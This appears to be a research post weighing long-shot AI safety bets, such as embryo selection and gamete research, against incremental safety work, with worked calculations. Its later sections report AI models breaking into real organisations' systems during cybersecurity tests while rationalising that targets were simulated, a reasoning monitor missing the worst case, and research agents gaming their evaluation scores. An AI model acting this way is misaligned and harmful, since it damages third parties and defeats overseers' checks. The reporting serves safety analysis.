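Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers and found that opportunity matters too. Those with higher scores went on to publish more mathematics, but competitors from poorer countries published much less than equally successful competitors from richer ones. This gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's hope of influencing what enhanced children do, since talented people respond to the opportunities they have. But at present AI companies offer far more opportunities than alignment research does.

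### How much intelligence anyone can add today

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. The ranking uses a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic differences. The average gain depends on how many embryos the couple has and how well the score predicts IQ:

average gain ≈ *i* × 15 × √(*v* ÷ 2)

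Here *v* is the share of differences in IQ that the score predicts, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by 2 because siblings differ genetically by only about half as much as unrelated people. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score lies above the couple's average, about 1.5 for ten embryos and 2.5 for a hundred.

| Share of IQ differences the score predicts | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
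|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 15% | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 50% | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

The bottom row matches estimates that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, which assumed a far better score than anyone had then. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated that the technology of the time would add about 2.5 points on average. They also tested scores for height in large families with grown children, and in most of them the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

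Companies claim larger gains. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American company, was telling customers that picking the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. For that to be true, by the formula above, its score would have to predict about 14% of the differences in IQ. That is plausible for a newer score, but some of what these scores predict comes from the kind of family a child grows up in, which doesn't help anyone choose between embryos from the same parents.

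All of these gains are calculated estimates. The first known child whose parents chose an embryo by polygenic score was born in 2020, and her parents were selecting against disease. Researchers will need many more such children, and another decade or two, to measure how selection affects adult intelligence.

Gains of this size would hardly affect AI in either direction. Suppose one child in a hundred gained six IQ points through selection. Those children would be about three and a half times as likely to have an IQ above 145, but the number of people above 145 in their generation would grow by only about 2.5%. Even one child in a hundred may be too high an estimate, since IVF accounts for about one birth in 40 in the United States.

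Strong enhancement would take several rounds of selection or many genetic edits. In iterated selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, with no child born in between. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of picking the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by up to 65 points. That estimate holds only if the genetic score used to pick embryos still predicts IQ far outside the range of the people it was based on, which nobody has tested.

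The method depends on in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from other cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team in Japan grew mouse eggs from ordinary body cells in 2016 and produced healthy pups, but this has proved much harder with human cells. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and got them to shed half their chromosomes, as a natural egg does. They fertilised 82 of these eggs. About 9% reached the stage at which a clinic might transfer an embryo, but these had abnormal chromosomes. Each egg made this way uses up a donated egg, so the technique can't supply the large numbers that iterated selection needs. Hayashi told The Guardian in 2025 that he expected laboratories to produce viable human eggs or sperm in about seven years.

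Gene editing is even further from raising intelligence. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, in whom he had tried to change a single gene to protect them from HIV. In 2020 Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University used the same tool, CRISPR, to cut one gene in human embryos. The cells failed to repair about half of the cuts and then lost large parts of the chromosome. Newer tools damage DNA less, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and for most of them nobody is sure which change in the DNA is responsible. Peter Visscher and colleagues wrote in Nature in 2025 that experts expect editing many genes at once in embryos to become feasible within three decades. They were considering disease, where a successful edit is easier to recognise.

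The order in which these methods arrive matters for Benson-Tilsen's argument. If AI development gains from somewhat more intelligent people and alignment mainly from extremely intelligent ones, modest enhancement would come first and help AI development more than alignment. A programme that stopped at embryo selection could then do harm, as an unfinished brain emulation might, though the calculation above suggests the harm would be very small.

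### Decades before the first results

Benson-Tilsen thinks that between $200 million and $1 billion might make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years. He allows another 15 to 20 years for the enhanced children to grow up and begin contributing. On that schedule, the first of them would start work between about 2046 and 2056, and there would be very few at first. Others expect a much longer wait. One commenter on his essay guessed about 50 years, because cautious regulators would want to see a lightly modified generation grow up healthy before allowing larger changes. Millidge expects it to take until the last decades of the century.

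Most AI timelines are shorter than this. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and AI has advanced quickly since then. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably arrive within 20 years, while Benson-Tilsen thinks it will probably take longer. The heads of the leading AI companies talk about much shorter timelines.

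In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he sees no good case for being confident that AGI will come that soon. He thinks current AI gets most of its skill from copying what people have already worked out, and that it is still poor at forming new concepts.

He also argues that it is worth making the world safe sooner, even if AGI will probably arrive first. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and something would make the world safe in 50 years. Getting it in 40 years instead helps if AGI would have arrived during the ten years between. He calculates this for annual chances of 5% and 10%, and the table adds 2%.

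| Annual chance of AGI | Half of the risk has passed after | Chance of no AGI after 25 years | Gain from a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 60% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | 1.0 percentage point |

The argument has force because even one percentage point of extinction risk is a great deal. But it assumes that enhanced people are certain to make the world safe and that they don't bring AGI closer in the meantime. In the 5% row, suppose enhanced adults start work in year 25 and make the world safe in year 40, while a world without enhancement finds some other way to safety in year 50. The world with enhancement is then safer only if enhanced people raise the annual chance of AGI from 5% to less than about 8.2%. Above that, it is more dangerous.

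The long wait also weakens the case against enhancement. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, today's embryos will still be at school, too young to help either AI companies or alignment researchers. Most of the mechanisms in *HIA and X-risk part 2* require that AGI takes several decades or that governments halt it, and enhancement could help only under those same conditions. The race motive is an exception, because a company or government that expected enhanced rivals might speed up its AI work long before those rivals had grown up.

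### Implants, drugs and other ways to enhance adults

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop his own work to join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do it. He doubts that anything smaller would be faster than reprogenetics. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying living people, but nobody has comparable data on ways to change an adult brain. Each experiment might take months or years. Researchers can use animals to test whether a treatment is safe, but can learn little from them about whether it makes people better at mathematics. The skull and the blood-brain barrier keep most treatments out, and adult brains have lost much of their flexibility. He therefore expects adult methods to take decades too.

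Existing brain implants restore abilities that people have lost. Paralysed patients have used them to move a cursor or to turn attempted speech into text. The closest result to enhancement is from 2018, when Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that electrical stimulation of the hippocampus improved patients' scores on memory tasks by about 35%. Improving memory is still far from helping people have better ideas. The result also may not carry over to healthy people, because the patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

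Stimulant drugs have disappointed too. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers one of three prescription stimulants or a placebo, and asked them to choose the most valuable set of objects that would fit in a bag. The drugs made them try harder but choose less well.

If an implant or drug did raise adult intelligence substantially, it could take effect before AGI arrived, even if AGI were only a few years away. Unlike with enhanced children, there would be no twenty-year warning. The first users would be adults with established careers and enough money to pay for brain surgery or an experimental treatment. Many AI researchers have the money and a strong reason to want an advantage over their rivals, whereas an alignment researcher at a small non-profit might have to wait until the price came down.

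## What is lost when researchers leave incremental safety work

A long-shot bet can do harm without leaking anything or misleading anyone. If it employs people who would otherwise have made current AI systems safer, nobody may do that work. How much this matters depends on how hard alignment is, so it helps to separate three possible worlds:

- In the easy world, AI turns out safe with little effort, and it hardly matters what safety researchers do.
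- In the incremental world, the ordinary work of testing and fixing each generation of AI decides the outcome.
- In the long-shot world, ordinary work fails however many people do it, and only a successful long shot could help.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic is a great company if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are well beyond those methods.

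### A calculation with three worlds

Moving researchers to long shots makes a good outcome less likely in the incremental world and may make it more likely in the long-shot world. The numbers in this example are invented. The incremental world and the long-shot world each have a probability of 40%, and the easy world has a probability of 20%. Moving 100 of 1,000 safety researchers to long shots cuts the chance of a good outcome in the incremental world from 70% to 67% and raises it in the long-shot world from 1% to 2%.

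change = 0.4 × (−3) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.8 percentage points

The move doubles the chance of success in the long-shot world, but the overall chance of a good outcome still falls, from 48.4% to 47.6%. Moving people pays only if:

probability of long-shot world ÷ probability of incremental world > points lost in the incremental world ÷ points gained in the long-shot world

Here the right-hand side is 3, so the long-shot world has to be more than three times as likely as the incremental world. The table uses the same losses and gains with different probabilities.

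| View | Easy world | Incremental world | Long-shot world | Effect of moving 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 40% | 10% | −1.1 points |
| The illustration | 20% | 40% | 40% | −0.8 points |
| Break-even | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0 |
| Pessimist | 0% | 10% | 90% | +0.6 points |

Two people could therefore agree about what each researcher would achieve and still disagree about where those researchers should work. The calculation also leaves out leaks, false assurance and any extra talent for AI companies, all of which would count against the move.

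The one-point gain in the long-shot world is probably the least certain estimate. If 100 more people raised the chance of success there from 1% to only 1.1%, the long-shot world would have to be 30 times as likely as the incremental world for their move to be worthwhile.

### How many people work on each

In 2025 about 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety at organisations known for it, and about 490 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The two groups together had about 400 people in 2022. These figures are rough and probably too low, since they leave out many academics and Chinese groups. For example, they include ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but one of the centre's researchers counts about 18.

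The number of technical researchers has grown by about 21% a year. At that rate, the field would have about 750 in 2026 and would replace 100 departing researchers in less than a year. Chinese research is growing too. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

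Only about ten of the 620 people worked on anything like a long shot. Eight studied the theory of idealised reasoning, as MIRI used to. One worked on provable safety at ARIA, and the last was Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe. This count excludes the teams ARIA funds elsewhere and nearly everyone who works on brain emulation, a field that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate has fewer than 500 people worldwide. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggests that someone who joined him in trying to speed up human intelligence enhancement might be only the third person to do so.

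Long shots have therefore taken very few people from incremental work so far. Even if all ten would otherwise have done incremental work, the loss in the illustration would be 0.3 points in the incremental world, or about 0.1 points overall. The larger loss would come only if funders or prominent researchers persuaded a sizeable part of the field to switch to long shots.

### Who would otherwise do incremental work

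The illustration assumes that all 100 people would have stayed in incremental work. If only some would have, the loss is smaller but the gain is the same. If the incremental and long-shot worlds are equally likely, the move breaks even when about 33 of the 100 come from incremental work, and is a net gain if fewer do.

Most of the people a biological long shot needs would come from outside AI safety research. If nobody cared about AI, a stem cell biologist who grows human eggs from skin cells would probably do other stem cell research, and a neuroscientist who maps zebrafish brains would probably still map them. Although they might not have chosen to retrain for safety research, some could have. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists funded or free programmes that accept outsiders, and most of these require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning.

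Logicians and verification engineers could more easily do incremental safety work, because AI companies badly need people who can secure computer systems. Mathematicians are also starting to move into AI safety. *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. If it succeeds, a mathematician who joins a project on provable safety might otherwise have worked at the institute rather than in academia.

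Of the people who work on long shots, those who start them are the most likely to come from AI safety, but they may not have done incremental work. In a discussion of *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen says he spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, before he turned to enhancement. His work was theoretical, so incremental research lost little when he left. Some long-shot researchers might otherwise have gone into AI development, and long shots would have kept them from speeding it up. They would have had plenty of jobs to choose from, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings in AI development between 2010 and early 2026.

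The loss also depends on how easily someone else could fill the gap. Research fellowships in AI safety often accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to complete one in 2026. If a recent graduate leaves for a long shot, another with similar skills can probably take the job. Senior researchers are much harder to replace. Many organisations can't take on more juniors because they have nobody to supervise them, so when one experienced person leaves, the field may also lose the work of several beginners.

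### Would the money move too?

Not all the money for long shots comes from funders of incremental safety work. ARIA funds many kinds of science, so if it had not funded provable safety, it would probably have spent the money on something unrelated to AI safety. Medical charities and government agencies pay for brain mapping. Fertility companies and their investors have their own reasons to pay for embryo selection, since nearly all the technology also helps parents avoid passing on diseases.

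A long-shot project that sought money from safety philanthropists would compete more directly with incremental safety work. These philanthropists give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and well over half of that probably comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its grants include one of $36 million to Redwood Research, a small safety organisation (Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Benson-Tilsen estimates that making strong reprogenetics technically possible would cost $200 million to $1 billion, which might take up much of the safety philanthropists' budget for several years.

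More money for AI safety is probably coming. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. They can give it to any cause, though, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that safety donors outside those companies also have much of their wealth tied to AI. After such a crash, long shots and incremental work would compete for far less money.

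For now, people who can judge proposals may be scarcer than money. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, and said they leave good opportunities unfunded because they lack the time. A proposal to grow human eggs from skin cells would take them longer to judge than a familiar kind of AI project. A long shot with its own donors and expert reviewers would avoid most of this demand on their time.

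### What incremental work has achieved lately

Losing researchers from incremental safety work matters mainly if that work achieves something. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) suggests that it can fix problems researchers know how to measure. In the study, AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 did the work, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

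For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on several benchmarks. They then shared the results and tried again. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy a more capable model's answers. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

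The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while six human researchers' proposals closed 20% on average (Anthropic), though the best human proposal did much better.

Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on each. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

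They also ran a test closer to real AI development. A less capable Claude model created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. This took about 60 hours and only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. In a related project, *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce flattery, political bias and vulnerability to a type of attack that gets round a model's safeguards.

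These results are good evidence that incremental work still makes progress, but they are little evidence about the long-shot world. Every method was tested against failures that already had a benchmark. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is new or too rare to measure, and that they didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training. A superintelligence might fail in ways nobody has measured in weaker systems, as MIRI fears.

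### What it missed

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another insisted that everything was simulated despite clear evidence to the contrary.

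Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It had seen milder forms of both. But its pre-release checks "did not warn us" how severe they could be, because it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would also have missed the worst incident, because the monitor relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated.

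Anthropic then recreated the situation and tested newer models. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the worst incident, did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic found no single cause for the improvement, but thinks changes to how it trained the newer models probably helped. Those models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation, so the 30% may not show how they would behave with real targets.

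Believers in the incremental world can point out that a serious problem appeared while it was still survivable, that researchers investigated it, and that newer models seem to have it less, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. Pessimists can reply that developers learned of the problem only after a model had caused harm, and that there would be no second chance with a much more capable system. The incidents fit both views, but they show that incremental researchers still have useful work to do.

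They also show how much depends on a few organisations. Anthropic has asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate the four incidents independently. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood Research (Stan). In 2025 METR had about 31 people and Redwood about ten. If five of Redwood's researchers had left to work on a long shot, the field would have shrunk by less than 1%, but one of the few groups able to investigate such incidents would have lost about half its staff.

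### Diminishing returns

Defenders of long shots can argue that incremental safety is now crowded enough that losing 100 people would cost little. The first researchers in a field take the most promising problems, and later ones add less. A simple way to model this is to assume that each doubling of the field adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success. If *d* is that number, shrinking the field from 1,000 to 900 costs:

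*d* × log₂(1,000 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.15 × *d*

The table uses the same one-point gain and the same 40% probabilities as before.

| Points added by doubling the incremental field | Points lost if 100 of 1,000 leave | Overall effect of moving them |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | −0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | −0.2 points |
| 5 | 0.8 | +0.1 points |
| 2 | 0.3 | +0.3 points |

The original illustration therefore implies that doubling the field would add about 20 points, which is a fairly optimistic estimate for incremental work. At these probabilities, the move is better if doubling the field would add less than about 6.6 points. No experiment has measured the actual gain from doubling the field. A shortage of senior researchers suggests that the returns from adding juniors diminish quickly, but also that the field would lose a lot if senior researchers left.

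Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument from neglectedness. He asks whether someone would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on speeding up enhancement. In the doubling model, if doubling each field had the same value, the third person on enhancement would add about 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th on safety.

But the comparison exaggerates the difference. Thousands of geneticists and stem cell biologists already work on the methods enhancement needs, so the third person to promote enhancement as a way to reduce AI risk is far from the third to advance the technology. Benson-Tilsen says these fields make progress on their own. Some projects also achieve little until they reach a certain size, and three people can't run a biotechnology programme that might cost $1 billion. An early organiser could still do a lot of good by raising money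 and recruiting scientists who would not otherwise have worked on enhancement, and this would take almost nobody from incremental safety work.

Benson-Tilsen also has a more direct reason to discount the loss. In the discussion of *New cause area*, he says that alignment is not remotely on track to be solved in time and that adding resources "basically doesn't help at the moment". If he's right about the whole problem, the long-shot world is much more likely than the incremental one. But his judgement comes from years of work on aligning AI far more capable than people, and it doesn't rule out researchers making the next generation of AI safer.

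### Starting slow research early

Adding more people later can't speed up some kinds of research. Enhanced children need about 20 years to grow up, and a brain-mapping project may spend years building microscopes before it produces useful data. Funders who wait until incremental work has clearly failed will start these projects too late.

Benson-Tilsen compares this to a losing card player, who should play for the few cards that could still win the game rather than for small gains that leave him losing. He also points out that a pause in AI development only gives people more time, which somebody has to use to find a lasting solution. If there is only one such solution, finding it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. This is a good reason to start looking during a pause, or before one that seems likely, but a weaker reason if AGI will probably arrive before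 the solution does.

Many people now expect AI to advance very soon. Mowshowitz says in *AI #194* (November 2026) that a METR report on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research led many people to shorten their forecasts, though he thinks some of them overreacted. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, incremental researchers are doing their most important work now, and slow projects can't finish in time. If governments delay it for decades, losing some people to slow projects today does less harm, because the field will have time to train replacements.

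### How large a share long shots should get

Another reply is that people can be divided between safety and enhancement. Benson-Tilsen argues that people usually decide where to work without checking what others have chosen. If each person correctly concludes that AI safety matters more than enhancement, they may all go into safety and leave almost nobody working on enhancement. Riccardo Zucco, a commenter on *New cause area*, prefers to work on alignment directly but would give enhancement some money as a "secondary strategy", a hedge against uncertainty about the future.

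The doubling model suggests how large that share should be. The best split is the one where the last person in each group adds the same amount, so the number of people in each group should be proportional to:

probability of the world × points added by doubling the group

Suppose the incremental and long-shot worlds are equally likely, and doubling the number of people on long shots adds one point in the long-shot world. If doubling the number of people on incremental work adds 20 points in the incremental world, about 48 of 1,000 people should work on long shots. If it adds only five points, about 167 of the 1,000 should work on them.

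So even someone who favours incremental work would want more than ten of 620 researchers on long shots, if those ten were the only people working on them. But this argument justifies only a minority share, and only for long shots whose other risks are small. Someone who moves to brain emulation, for example, might be working on a neglected approach but also helping to create neuromorphic AI. Long shots also differ in where their researchers come from, so a funder who wanted more of them could choose those that draw mainly on people outside AI safety.

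### If AI does the research

Automated research could ease the shortage of safety researchers. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving an agent a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve its results. If agents can reliably fix well-understood failures, a researcher who would have spent the next two years fixing them could leave without much loss.

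Other human researchers could become more valuable, though. Somebody still has to notice a new kind of failure and build a benchmark for it. Five agents can then work on the problem day and night, so losing that person may also mean losing the agents' work. Chen and colleagues also found that agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught these cases, but they warn that a more determined agent might manipulate its evaluation, and people would have to detect the manipulation.

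Anthropic has reported that its agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Agents may also be less useful for safety than for making AI more capable. *AI #194* reports second-hand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if both are automated.

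Automation would also change which long shots are worth a researcher's time. As with ARIA's cancelled grant, AI companies may soon develop the same abilities anyway. A logician who leaves incremental safety work to build proof-writing AI may therefore give up two years of that work to get the AI only a few months sooner. AI can help much less with a ten-year biology experiment, and most of the people who would run one would not otherwise work on AI safety.
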